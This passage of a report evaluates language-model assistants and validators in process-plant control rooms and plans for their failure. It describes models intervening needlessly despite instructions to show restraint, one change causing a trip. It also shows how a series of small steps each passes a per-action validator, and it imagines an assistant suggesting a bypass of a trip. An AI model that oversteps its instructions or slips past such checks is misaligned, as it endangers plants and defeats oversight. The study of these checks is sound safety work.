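Llama's improvement from 13 stops to 7 is the best apparent evidence for deterministic gates, but the gates could have prevented four of those six stops without catching a bad proposal. In four scenarios, a single pump failed and a spare was available. Without a validator, Llama did nothing, so there was no bad proposal to catch. With gates T0 to T3, it started the spare within 2.5 minutes. The gates required Llama to write a record with evidence and procedural steps, which probably guided it to the right command. Vyas and Mercangöz accept that their experiment can't separate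 the effect of the record from the effect of rejecting actions.

Stronger models can also fail to act, which leaves a validator that only checks proposals with nothing to reject. In some runs of Alhazmi's study of abnormal plant conditions, a model left the product's composition 13.6 percentage points from its target. The model corrected the problem once the software explicitly reported the difference between target and measurement.

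Giving a model more information doesn't always prevent bad proposals. Vyas and Mercangöz gave two models extra material, including an operating manual, for six difficult scenarios. In several trials, both models still proposed increasing the flow out of a drum that was already draining, even though they had the relevant readings. An answerability audit, which checks for missing information, would not explain those errors.

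A more direct way to measure a validator is to give it proposals known to be bad. In a separate test, Vyas and Mercangöz presented one inadmissible proposal in each of the 20 scenarios, and the gates blocked 12: four attempts to bypass a protection function, six requests for emergency measures without the required evidence, and two set-point changes with missing procedural steps. The other eight (40%) got through, and a protection function with that failure rate would be well outside SIL 1. But the test was a small demonstration with proposals written in advance, so 40% isn't a reliable estimate of the miss rate in normal use.

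A high rejection rate doesn't prove that a validator is effective, because a validator can also block useful actions. Under T0 to T3, many rejections were for incomplete records, steps in the wrong order or citations to evidence that the trusted log didn't contain. With repeated decisions, the digital twin accepted only 3% of GPT-5 nano's first proposals because it initially required a full recovery. It could later choose a partial remedy if that was better than doing nothing.

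In four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within its limits. Unless a combination of actions would have worked, the best a validator could do was refuse the proposals and hand the problem to a person.

### A perfect twin and a stopped clock

The digital twin was an exact copy of the simulated plant, including its current state and active faults. A twin of a real plant wouldn't match it this closely. Vyas and Mercangöz didn't test what happens when the twin is wrong, for example because it assumes that a leaking drum is sound.

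The tests also paused the plant while the agent and validator worked. For GPT-5 nano with one decision per fault, a decision took an average of 8 seconds without a validator, 28 with gates T0 to T3 and 118 with the digital twin. Mistral took 405 seconds with the twin, on slower local hardware. When the pump that returns liquid to the column fails, the plant trips about 414 seconds later. If the plant had kept running, Mistral would have had about 9 seconds left to detect the fault and start the spare pump.

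In the earlier heater experiments, Vyas and Mercangöz measured an average of 34 seconds per decision with physical heaters and 12 seconds with a simulated pair. The physical heaters kept changing temperature while the model revised its answer, so its readings went out of date and it needed more retries.

Vyas and Mercangöz are also among the four developers of ADMITBench, so they were testing their own gates. They did publish results that don't favour the gates, including Qwen's extra stop and the eight bad proposals that got through. An independent team still needs to repeat the comparison with an imperfect twin and a running clock.

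### Stronger models and a validator that hardly mattered

Alhazmi, who works for the chemical company SABIC, used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant based on a real one. The study ran 13 scenarios with three patterns of measurement noise each, making 39 episodes. In five scenarios, the plant recovers from a disturbance without help. In another five, the plant trips under basic control. In the remaining three, the target product grade changes too much for basic control to follow.

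The model could change set points within limits, activate protective controls that engineers had already designed, start approved procedures, do nothing, or shut the plant down. A validator checked the size and timing of each change. For set points and protective controls, it also ran a six-hour simulation. Accepted actions took effect after a simulated delay of three minutes.

| Configuration | Episodes within limits, of 39 | Proposals that failed the fixed checks |
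|---|---|---|
| Basic control alone | 24 | Not applicable |
| Basic plus advanced control designed by engineers | 39 | Not applicable |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort | 39 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 38 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 13 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 27 |

Alhazmi then repeated the high-effort Sonnet runs without the simulation check, and again without any validator. The plant stayed within its limits in all 39 episodes both times. In the original runs, the simulation had rejected nothing, and the fixed checks had rejected only three proposals that were at or just beyond a limit.

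This is good evidence that the validator wasn't responsible for Sonnet's result, but weaker evidence that a plant could do without a validator. Alhazmi didn't repeat the test with GLM-5.2, which had nine times as many rejected proposals. Even without the validator, the software interface prevented Sonnet from operating valves directly, and Sonnet could still simulate an action before proposing it.

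A fixed table of rules, with access to the same plant data and actions, achieved the same outcome as Sonnet. It reduced production when the pressure became critical and turned on the protective controls when alarms persisted. Sonnet identified the cause in all 15 episodes where the plant would have tripped under basic control, while the rule table did so in only two. An episode counted as correct if any of the model's diagnoses during it was right, and its final diagnosis was right less often. A correct diagnosis could help the staff who repair the fault, but keeping the plant running in these scenarios didn't require a language model. A model might have an advantage with faults for which engineers have no ready-made response, but the study didn't include any.

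### When acceptable steps add up to a trip

The four model configurations produced 156 episodes, three of which ended in a trip. The validator had approved every action that contributed to those trips.

In one episode, GLM-5.2 responded to a random feed disturbance that would have corrected itself. It diagnosed several faults at once, turned on protective controls, cut production and moved set points. Together, these changes drained a vessel called the stripper, and the plant tripped after 16.5 hours. In another episode, Sonnet at low effort mistook a feed imbalance for a sticking valve, and its corrections let the stripper overfill. The third trip happened after GLM-5.2 replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one.

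The validator checked one action at a time by simulating the plant's future with and without it, starting from the current state. After an action moved the plant closer to a limit, the next comparison started from that new position. The simulation also had no data on the actual disturbance, so it could predict a safe result for an action that later contributed to a trip.

The T4 rule that Vyas and Mercangöz used makes this easy to calculate. It measures the remaining margin as a fraction of the normal one. On the invented vessel, that gives:

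margin = (26 − pressure) / (26 − 20)

The rule rejects an action that crosses the limit or leaves the margin more than 0.2 lower than doing nothing would. It therefore rejects a request to raise the set point directly from 20 to 23 bar, which would reduce the margin from 1 to 0.5. It accepts an increase to 21 bar because that lowers the margin by only 0.17. The rule then compares 22 bar with 21, and later 23 with 22, and accepts both steps because each lowers the margin by less than 0.2. After these three steps, the vessel is at 23 bar, which halves the time between a blockage and the trip.

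The validator could prevent this by comparing every proposal with the original 20 bar. The second step would then bring the total loss to 0.33, and the rule would reject it. A fixed cap of 20.5 bar would stop even the first step. Neither check would necessarily have protected the stripper, because GLM-5.2 changed several settings that together affected it. A validator for that case has to follow the whole sequence and compare the plant's actual behaviour with the prediction. Vyas and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring for long-running actions, and Alhazmi suggests checking the trajectory as it develops instead of isolated actions. Mathematical proof that a plant will remain stable would be stronger, but Du and Chan call the widespread lack of such proofs the field's central open problem.

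Fewer interventions would also reduce the danger. In 60 episodes across the four configurations, basic control alone would have kept the plant within its limits. The models intervened in 42 of them, despite instructions to show restraint when a disturbance would correct itself. These needless changes had no serious effect in 41 episodes, but in the other they caused the 16.5-hour trip.

### What 39 successes can establish

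The model was needed in only 15 of the 39 successful episodes, because only those would otherwise have ended in a trip. They give the bound of about 18% on the failure rate mentioned earlier, which is too high to show that the limit for SIL 1 is met. Counting all 39 as independent successes may appear to meet that limit, because the 3/n rule then puts the failure rate below about 8% with 95% confidence.

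The episodes weren't fully independent either. If the noise patterns hardly affected the outcome, the 39 episodes amount to only 13 independent successes, with a bound of about 21%, and the 15 amount to five, with a bound of about 45%. These bounds also don't cover faults with no known remedy, because Alhazmi selected hazardous scenarios that the engineers' advanced control could handle in every run.

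The study's results are more credible because Alhazmi fixed the scenarios in advance and didn't use them to improve the prompt, and because models from three developers did well. They support the claim that language models are now steady enough to be useful above the basic control system, at least in a slow process with well-designed remedies and limited authority. But Alhazmi goes further and rejects the view that they are too random to be relied upon "in or above a safety-critical loop". The models worked only above the loop, and the protective interlocks could stop the plant regardless of what the models did. When a model and its validator both failed, the plant lost a production run. The experiments don't show what would happen if a plant relied on the validator instead of its interlocks.

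## What happens when the advice is wrong or the assistant is unavailable?

When an assistant only advises, the operator is the last check on its advice and has to run the plant without it when it stops working. Four kinds of failure need different responses: wrong advice, advice based on old data, output that stops without warning, and an announced loss of service.

Suppose the assistant for the invented vessel reads a copy of the pressure reading, which the gateway sends every second. It warns the operator when the pressure starts to rise and suggests a cause.

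| Failure | How staff notice | Who or what decides | What takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice: it blames a drifting transmitter, but the outlet is blocked | The control system's own transmitter shows the same rise | The operator rejects the advice | The approved procedure for high pressure |
| Old data: its copy of the pressure froze at 20 bar | The time beside the reading is old, or the main screen shows a different pressure | A simple program withholds the advice | The live reading on the main screen |
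| Silence: it has crashed and gives no warning | A timer beside its screen has received no signal for 10 seconds | The timer marks it as out of service | The 24-bar alarm |
| Announced loss: the developer has suspended the model | A notice or an error message | The shift supervisor tells the crew to work without it | Printed procedures and ordinary document searches |

In all four cases the trip still closes the feed at 26 bar, unless someone has bypassed it on the assistant's advice. A clock can detect that data is old or that the assistant has stopped responding. Of the four failures, a plausible wrong diagnosis depends most on people to catch it, because no simple device can detect it.

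### How people respond to advice

The most relevant experiments come from a European project that used a simulator of a formaldehyde plant. Its support software combined a probabilistic model of the plant with software trained by trial and error, rather than using a language model. It showed operators what had failed, what might follow and which steps to take.

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) divided 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, into four groups. The first group had a basic control screen. The second also had a system that filtered out less important alarms, the third had that plus on-screen procedures, and the fourth had all of these plus the AI support. In two of the three scenarios, a fault in the nitrogen supply let the pressure in a tank fall. In the third scenario, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, and the operator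 had to keep a reactor from overheating for 18 minutes until a field worker could repair the fault.

The analysis covered 87 participants. In both nitrogen scenarios, the group with AI support reacted and recovered faster than the group with the same screens but no AI. In the alarm flood, the only statistically significant difference was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms. Filtering the alarms, a simpler measure, did help there, and the group that had it failed less often than the group with the basic screen. The AI comparison had 21 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the AI.

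Operators who react faster with an AI's help may also understand less of what the plant is doing. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, compared 23 people without the AI and 25 with it on the same simulator. They interrupted each run with questions to measure situation awareness, which is how well a person understands what the plant is doing and will do next. The AI group scored lower, but the two groups' ratings of their own awareness, given in a questionnaire after each scenario, did not differ significantly. The AI group apparently didn't notice that they understood less, so an owner can't rely on operators to report the problem. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the AI group relied on the software too much, though their experiment didn't test that explanation.

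The evidence on situation awareness is mixed, even within the project. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the AI increased situation awareness among 47 participants. The two papers share a simulator, several researchers and probably many participants, so the difference may come from how they measured awareness.

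None of these experiments was designed to test wrong advice, although in one nitrogen scenario the software first identified the wrong part as faulty, then corrected itself about 10 seconds later. The best evidence from a deliberate test comes from health care. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 nurses rated their concern about patients from 0 to 10. Accurate AI predictions improved participants' performance by 50 to 60%. When the prediction was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%, which probably means they were more concerned about the wrong patients. Notes on the relevant patient data had very little influence, even when they contradicted the prediction.

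Other people have been much harder to mislead. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US public and cadets at the West Point military academy made their own identification before seeing the AI's. The public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9% of trials, and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The experiment didn't test whether people miss a problem when the AI fails to mention it.

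One possible reason for the difference is that participants in the second experiment had already committed to an answer. When there is time, a plant can copy this by having the operator write down a diagnosis before opening the assistant's. The 20 seconds between the vessel's alarm and its trip are too short, but a slow leak or a rising temperature may leave enough time.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when a correction took extra work. For the vessel, the assistant's screen could make checking easier by showing the readings of both pressure transmitters next to any claim that one of them is drifting. The operator could then quickly reject a wrong claim. CISA and its partner agencies recommend training staff to check AI output against other sources, such as vibration and temperature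 sensors, voltage readings and their own senses.

### Bainbridge's argument about skill

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation can make skilled operators more necessary. Designers automate the tasks they understand well and leave the rest to people. Operators get little practice because the automation handles the ordinary days, but they have to take over when something unusual happens, which is when the work needs the most skill. The rest of the time they monitor a system that nearly always works, which people do poorly. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) adds that, in early experiments, people with very reliable but imperfect aids did worse than people with none. Those with aids missed events that the aids hadn't flagged and followed the aids' wrong instructions.

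Bainbridge wrote about conventional automation, but her argument may apply more strongly to a language-model assistant. A conventional controller moves the valve and leaves the diagnosis to the operator. An assistant offers a diagnosis as well, so the operator may lose practice at diagnosing faults, which they will have to do alone when the assistant fails. A 2014 study of pilots, summarized in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), points in this direction. It found that automation left pilots' hand-flying skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next.

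There is little direct evidence that newer AI causes people to lose skills. The same paper discusses a study of experienced doctors who look for growths in the bowel. After their hospitals introduced AI assistance, the share of examinations without AI in which they found a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so another change at the same time could explain the drop, and other researchers dispute what the study means. The figures can't be applied to a control room, but they give an owner a reason to measure what operators can do without the assistant before it fails.

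### Old data and silence

After a blockage, the error in an old pressure reading grows by 0.1 bar every second. To keep it below 0.5 bar, the software around the assistant must withhold its advice whenever the reading is more than 5 seconds old. A few lines of ordinary code can compare the reading's timestamp with a clock.

The controller has to timestamp each reading when it takes it. If the gateway adds the timestamp when it sends the copy, a frozen value will appear new every second. Real pressure readings also fluctuate slightly, so software can flag a value that hasn't changed for a minute. This check might have exposed the stuck gauge at Buncefield.

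The assistant's silence is dangerous because operators may take it to mean that nothing is wrong. If the assistant has crashed, an operator who relies on it to watch the pressure gets no warning until the alarm sounds, and unknowingly loses 40 of the 60 seconds before the trip.

To detect silent failures, engineers have the software send a regular signal, often called a heartbeat, to a timer. The vessel's gateway lets no data in, so the timer has to be beside the assistant's screen. If no signal arrives for 10 seconds, the timer turns on a light that reads "out of service". But one part of the software may keep sending the signal after the model has stopped responding. A better test is to feed the assistant data recorded during a blockage once an hour, clearly labelled as a test, and check that the right warning appears.

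An answer that arrives too late is no more useful than no answer. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025), a plan for a control-room assistant at the CERN physics laboratory, treats response time and availability as a single measure of whether the assistant answers in time to be useful. For the vessel, an assistant that takes 25 seconds to explain an alarm is effectively unavailable, because the trip will already have acted.

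### Why assistants become unavailable

An assistant on a vendor's server is available only if every link between the control room and that server is working. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services disrupted many online services for much of the day. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, made ChatGPT and Claude hard to reach for several hours. Neither assistant's developer caused the Cloudflare outage, so asking the developers about their own reliability wouldn't have revealed the risk.

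Developers also retire or suspend models. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 3.5, and did so that October. It suspended Claude Fable 5 for about 18 days after launching it in June 2026. Notice of a retirement gives the owner time to test a replacement, although two or three months may be too short for a plant that changes its systems only during planned shutdowns. A suspension may leave no time to test one.

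The service can also refuse a particular question while otherwise working normally. In May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with filters that block certain requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Questions from a chemical plant or a reactor can look similar to those requests. An operator might need to know how a toxic gas would spread from a broken pipe in order to protect people, but an attacker might ask in nearly the same words. Staff should find out which routine questions the filters block before they need the answers.

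The plant may cut its own connection to the assistant. Jaguar Land Rover, the British carmaker, shut down its computer systems after a cyber attack at the start of September 2025, and its factories stayed closed for more than a month. Blackouts, such as the one in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, can also cut internet connections.

Running the model on the owner's own computer removes some of these causes.

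| Cause | Does local hosting remove it? |
|---|---|
| A cloud or internet outage | Yes, but the owner's server can also fail |
| The developer retires or suspends the model | Yes, if the owner has a copy and may go on using it |
| A filter on the developer's server blocks a question | Yes |
| The model has learned in training to refuse the question | No |
| The plant cuts its outside connections after a cyber attack | Yes, unless the attack also affects the network that the local server uses |
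| A blackout | Only with backup power for the server, its screens and its network |

Running a local copy of the model does not prevent wrong advice, and may make it more common. Developers offer many of their strongest models only as an online service, so a plant that wants a local copy usually has to choose an open-weight model. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) tested one with 31 billion parameters that runs on a single workstation without a network. The test used 14 papers from a general engineering exam that US reactor operators once had to pass, with a pass mark of 80%. The model initially answered 52% of the questions correctly and failed every paper. After further training, and with access to reference handbooks, it passed eight papers and averaged just under 80%.

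That result is probably a little optimistic, because it comes from the best of eight configurations and some of the training questions closely resembled exam questions. The exam also doesn't cover emergency procedures or anything specific to one plant. The local model might therefore be a reasonable backup for looking up engineering principles, but the result gives little reason to trust its diagnosis of a particular vessel.

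### When to stop using the assistant

CISA and its partners advise owners to decide in advance when to return to systems without AI, for instance when the quality or safety of the AI's output falls below a set level. They say any process that uses AI should be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control. They also want the plant's existing safety and incident plans to cover how the AI could fail and how to bypass or replace it. Vendors that find signs a product can give improper advice should tell owners. The guidance contains no numerical thresholds, which is sensible because a suitable number depends on the process.

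The vessel's owner already has two automatic limits, 5 seconds for the age of the data and 10 seconds for silence. Some errors should also lead to suspension the first time they occur. For example, if the assistant suggests bypassing the trip without a permit, the shift supervisor should suspend the assistant until an engineer finds out why it did so.

For ordinary mistakes, suppose an engineer checks a random sample of 50 answers a week against the plant's documents, and about 2% have been wrong in the past. One wrong answer a week would then be normal. If the owner suspends the assistant after four or more wrong answers in a week, an assistant that has not got worse will be suspended by chance about once every 56 weeks. If the true error rate rises to 10%, the check has a 75% chance of catching it in any given week. A threshold of two would catch it more reliably, but would also suspend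 an unchanged assistant in about a quarter of weeks.

An engineer has to check a random sample of the assistant's suggestions by looking things up. In the CERN proposal, operators mark each suggestion as correct, partially correct or incorrect. This is quick and will reveal many errors, but not the ones the operators believed.

If the assistant's diagnoses have become unreliable, the supervisor can switch off only the diagnoses and let the crew keep using the assistant to find documents, provided that they read the documents themselves. A timer or a program may take the assistant out of service, but a person should put it back, after it has passed the recorded blockage test. Otherwise a faulty connection could switch it on and off repeatedly while the crew is dealing with an upset.

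### What operators fall back on

If the assistant fails, the plant still has four layers of fallback.

1. **Protection acts alone.** The vessel's trip and a grid's relays need no decision from the assistant or the operator.
2. **Ordinary automation continues.** The controller keeps regulating the pressure at the last accepted set point. On the vessel, that value can only be between 19.5 and 20.5 bar. Where the permitted range is wider, engineers should decide in advance whether the controller keeps the last value or returns to a standard one, because the reason for an unusual value may no longer apply.
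3. **Operators use approved procedures.** The control room needs printed copies, since a network failure that disables the assistant can also disable the document system. Someone has to replace them whenever a new revision comes out.
4. **Operators stop the equipment by hand.** A button wired directly to the feed valve's solenoid works without a network or any software. It is most useful for hazards that the trip doesn't measure, such as a fire outside the vessel.

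These layers must already work when the assistant fails. Buncefield had an emergency stop button, but nobody had connected it, so staff should press the vessel's button during a planned shutdown and time the valve's response. They also need a way to talk to field workers and neighbouring sites.

An assistant failure is harder to deal with halfway through a task than before the task begins. If the assistant is reading out the steps of a restart and stops after step 3, the crew may not agree on what they have done. Having someone tick off each completed step on a paper copy mostly solves this problem, but the crew should still compare the ticked steps with the actual valve positions before continuing.

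Owners can make an outage of the assistant easier to handle by keeping it separate from the tools operators already use. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI decision-support tools in a grid control room. GridOptions proposes several plans for relieving an overloaded line, and the operators choose one and carry it out. Because it is a standalone tool, the ordinary monitoring screens should be unaffected if it fails. The operators still have to remember how to work out a plan themselves.

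### Drills with the assistant switched off

A drill can show whether operators remember how to handle a fault without the assistant. The trainer simulates one fault with the assistant working and a similar fault with it switched off, and records how long the crew takes to find the cause and take the first correct action. The order of the two runs should vary between crews so that practice on the first run doesn't distort the comparison.

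Suppose the vessel's crews find a blocked outlet in 15 seconds with the assistant and in 35 without it. The trip comes 20 seconds after the alarm, so every blockage while the assistant is unavailable will stop the plant. The owner could accept those shutdowns, train the crews, or lower the alarm from 24 to 22 bar, which would give the operator 40 seconds but cause more alarms in normal running.

Drills also have to include bad advice, because a crew that copes well when the assistant is unavailable may still follow wrong advice that sounds confident. The Ohio State researchers recommend testing people together with AI that performs well, moderately and poorly. On the simulator, a trainer could have the assistant attribute a real rise in pressure to a faulty transmitter and see how many operators ask for a bypass. In another run, the trainer could stop the assistant without any message and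 measure how long it takes someone to notice.

Bainbridge's argument and the findings on pilots both suggest that the drills should concentrate on diagnosis. Turning valves by hand is worth practising too, but a crew first has to work out which valve to turn. On the real plant, staff can also practise working without the assistant during quiet shifts, when nobody is starting up or repairing equipment.

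### Can switching off a good assistant raise the risk?

The operators in the two nitrogen scenarios recovered faster with the AI, so taking it away would have slowed them down. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in a psychology magazine, argues that people who overrule a good AI often do worse than the AI alone, because they can't tell which of its recommendations are wrong. This fits the results for the public and the cadets, who rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. A supervisor who suspends the assistant after every small mistake may therefore do more harm than good.

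The argument has less force for drills, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 5% of blockages end in a trip when the operator has the assistant. Without it, the figure is 10% for operators who practise working alone and 30% for those who don't. The assistant is unavailable for 18 days a year, or about 5% of the time. The share of blockages that end in a trip is then:

With the assistant and drills: 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0525

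With the assistant but no drills: 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.0625

With no assistant at all: 0.10

On these numbers, the plant should keep the assistant, with or without drills. If the crews practise on the real plant for 48 hours a year, the assistant is off for another 0.5% of the time, which adds about 0.0003 to the first result. The drills save 0.01, more than 30 times as much. Drills on a simulator add no risk to the plant.

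The calculation assumes that outages and emergencies are unrelated. A blackout or a cyber attack can upset the plant and cut off the assistant at the same time, in which case operators will have to handle emergencies alone far more often than the 5% figure suggests. The owner of a grid or a reactor, where a shutdown doesn't end the emergency, has more reason than the vessel's owner to keep a good assistant running and to practise without it.

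## Which communications must still work in an emergency?

A blackout or a cyber attack can disable both the assistant and the telephones if they share a power supply or a network. Many sites now have internet phones, which use the same network switches as the office computers. Suppose the invented vessel's control room has such phones, on the same switch as the assistant's server. If the switch fails after a technician has taken the faulty restart procedure out to the vessel, the assistant can't send a correction and the shift supervisor can't ring the technician.

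The supervisor therefore needs a channel that shares no power supply, network or software with the assistant. This includes easily forgotten software, such as the phone directory. A separate channel also helps if the assistant is running but someone has tampered with it, since an intruder on the office network can't change what the supervisor says over a separate radio.

### The channels and how they fail

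| Channel | Whom it reaches | What it depends on | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated telephone line | Another control room | A cable, and batteries at both ends | A digger cuts the cable |
| Utility radio | Field crews across a region | Relay stations with batteries or generators | The batteries run down, or too many crews call at once |
| Satellite phone | Anyone whose own phone works | A charged handset, a view of the sky, the satellite company's ground station | It gets no signal indoors, or nobody has charged it |
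| Plant radio | Operators on the site | Handset batteries and usually a repeater, which relays the signal | Steel and concrete block the signal, or two people talk at once |
| Public address and alarm tones | Everyone on the site | Amplifiers, loudspeakers and backup power | Machinery drowns the message, and listeners can't reply |
| Runner | One place at a time | A safe route | Fire or gas blocks the way, or the runner garbles the message |

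Mobile phones are a poor substitute for these channels, because many masts have only a few hours of battery power and the public tends to call all at once. Runners need no equipment, but at 3 metres per second a runner takes 67 seconds to cover 200 metres. That is too slow to help with a blocked outlet on the vessel, but it may be fast enough to stop a restart. The runner should carry a written note.

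Two channels can look independent and still fail together. A radio base station and a telephone exchange may use the same battery, or two telephone cables may run in the same trench. To find such links, staff can run a planned test in which they switch off the assistant's server, the office network and the mains supply to the communications room, then make a call on each channel.

### Rules for plants and grids

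US chemical plants covered by the process safety rule must have an emergency action plan, including an alarm system for employees. Under 29 CFR 1910.165, people must be able to perceive the alarm above the local noise and light and recognize it as a signal to leave or take a planned action. Employers must test the system every two months, or every year if it monitors itself for faults. They must provide a backup, such as runners or telephones, while the system is out of service. Workplaces with ten or fewer employees may rely on direct voice communication if everyone can hear it.

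Grid rules cover calls between organizations in more detail. NERC's *COM-001-3 Communications* (2020) applies, among others, to reliability coordinators, which oversee the grid across a region. Each must be able to talk to the grid operators in its area and to neighbouring coordinators, and must designate an alternative way of reaching them. FERC (2015), the US federal energy regulator, cites NERC's explanation that the main and alternative methods must not use the same medium. That rules out two lines through one telephone network, but a telephone and a radio could still depend on the same battery.

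The previous version, NERC's *Reliability Standard COM-001-2*, required a test of the alternative every calendar month, and COM-001-3 keeps that requirement. COM-001-3 also covers calls inside a company. In *Can You Hear Me Now?*, Tate quotes the requirement for companies that run power stations, which includes links between a control centre and its field staff. If a control room loses its remote controls, staff at a substation can still operate the breakers by hand, but someone has to be able to tell them which ones.

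NERC's *EOP-008-2* deals with the loss of a whole control centre. The operator's backup plan must cover voice communications, power sources, data exchange and security. The backup must be fully working within two hours, and the plan must describe what staff do until then. A 2025 FERC paper lists EOP-008-2 as an approved standard, but NERC changes the last number with each revision, so operators should check for newer versions of all these standards before relying on their wording.

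In Europe, Article 41 of Regulation (EU) 2017/2196 on grid emergencies and restoration requires transmission and distribution operators, companies that provide restoration services, and certain large grid users to have a voice system with redundant equipment and at least 24 hours of backup power. Member states may require more than 24 hours. The regulation lets some generating units use a data link instead of a voice system if the transmission operator agrees. An implementation guide by ENTSO-E (2018), the association of Europe's transmission operators, repeats the 24-hour requirement.

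Under the chapter *Compliance and Review*, these organizations must test the communication systems at least once a year and their backup power at least every five years. The formula for hidden failures in a trip shows how much the interval matters. Suppose a link fails unnoticed once every ten years on average, and only a test reveals the failure. The average share of time it is out of action is then:

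Monthly test: 0.1 × (1/12) / 2 ≈ 0.004, or 1 hour in 240

Yearly test: 0.1 × 1 / 2 = 0.05, or 1 hour in 20

A backup battery with the same failure rate, tested every five years, would be dead more than a fifth of the time. An owner can avoid this by testing more often than the law requires or adding an alarm for low battery voltage.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The power systems of continental Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, which summarizes the official investigation, attributes the collapse to several interacting factors, including gaps in voltage control. Rising voltage caused generators to disconnect, which raised the voltage further.

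The grid operators were already in contact. According to the Comité de análisis 28A, the Spanish government's investigating committee, Spain's operator contacted its French counterpart at 12:04, after a first oscillation, and arranged to reduce exports by 800 megawatts from 12:07. At 12:15 Spain's operator asked Portugal's to accept a smaller flow. The Portuguese operator wanted to keep the existing flow for the rest of the hour, so they agreed to make the change at 13:00. After a second oscillation they moved the change forward to 12:30, and at 12:26 they agreed on a further cut from 12:45, but the grid collapsed first. Once the first large generating site disconnected, the collapse took about half a minute, too fast for anyone to negotiate a response.

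During the restoration, operators had to coordinate across borders, because electricity from France and Morocco helped restart parts of the Spanish grid. Power Peak Digest, a trade publication, reports that the grid operators kept in touch through direct calls, a shared awareness system and e-mail. Portugal's transmission system was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's at 04:00, after about 12 and 15½ hours. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish operator, reports that 99.95% of demand was back by 07:00. The restoration therefore fitted within the 24 hours of backup power that Article 41 requires. With only 12 hours of backup, a site still without mains power could have lost its telephones before Spain's transmission system was fully restored.

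Public networks did much worse. The Wikipedia article *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* reports that satellite communications increased while network traffic fell to 17% of its normal level, a figure it attributes to the monitoring group NetBlocks. Part of the fall probably came from homes whose routers had no power, so the figure doesn't show what share of mobile calls failed. A plant whose emergency plan relied on mobile phones would still have been in trouble. After the blackout, Spain's energy and competition regulator also recommended improvements for other affected sectors (CNMC, 2026).

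The available evidence suggests that the links between national operators kept working, but there is less evidence about operators' communications than about the electrical causes. ENTSO-E's summary doesn't cover communications, and a trade publication's account of calls between national operators doesn't show how easily each operator reached its own field crews.

### Ohio, August 2003

Telephones also worked in the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report, *August 14th Blackout*, describes more than an hour of telephone warnings to FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility whose alarm software had failed. The callers included a neighbouring utility, AEP, and two reliability coordinators, MISO and PJM.

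| Time | Grid and computers | Telephone calls |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stops working | |
| 14:27 | A line shared with AEP trips and reconnects | At 14:32 AEP reports it, but FirstEnergy has seen nothing |
| 14:41 to 14:54 | The main server and then its backup fail | Automatic pages go to the IT staff, who don't tell the control room |
| 15:05 | A first major line trips and stays out | At 15:19 AEP confirms the 14:27 trip, and FirstEnergy replies that it has no alarms |
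| 15:32 | A second major line trips | From 15:35, two power stations and MISO call about problems |
| 15:41 | The line shared with AEP trips for good | At 15:42 an operator tells the IT staff that nothing is updating |
| 15:56 | A remaining line is overloaded | PJM warns FirstEnergy, which can't confirm the overload |
| 16:06 | The overloaded line trips and the blackout spreads | |

The operators compared each warning with their own screens and took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing had happened. The rest of the system was still collecting mostly valid data, so they could have searched for the tripped lines themselves, but they didn't know they had to. For part of the afternoon, the screens took up to 59 seconds to refresh. The pens on several paper charts drew flat lines at the last valid measurement, and there is no sign that anyone noticed.

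Some of the callers were unsure or mistaken. A minute after its second call, AEP decided to treat the evidence of the trip as a "fluke". MISO called at 15:36 to discuss what would happen if a certain line failed, unaware that it had tripped four minutes earlier. A tree-trimming crew that had seen a fault named the wrong line, and the operator could see power flowing on the line it named.

Nobody put the reports together. The operator who told the IT staff at 15:42 apparently didn't tell his colleagues then. The IT staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed it, but they didn't ask the control room whether the alarms were working. At 15:56, FirstEnergy still thought the trouble was mainly on AEP's system.

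The calls also conveyed information rather than orders. The investigators' simulations indicate that disconnecting 500 to 1,000 megawatts of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have prevented the line trip at 16:06. FirstEnergy, MISO, PJM and AEP ordered no such emergency action because they didn't know or understand enough about the state of the grid.

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to decisions and failures to act by people and organizations, and doesn't accept "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation. That seems fair, because other people had the right information and were passing it on. But the software couldn't alert operators when it failed, so they had no reason to distrust screens that showed no alarms.

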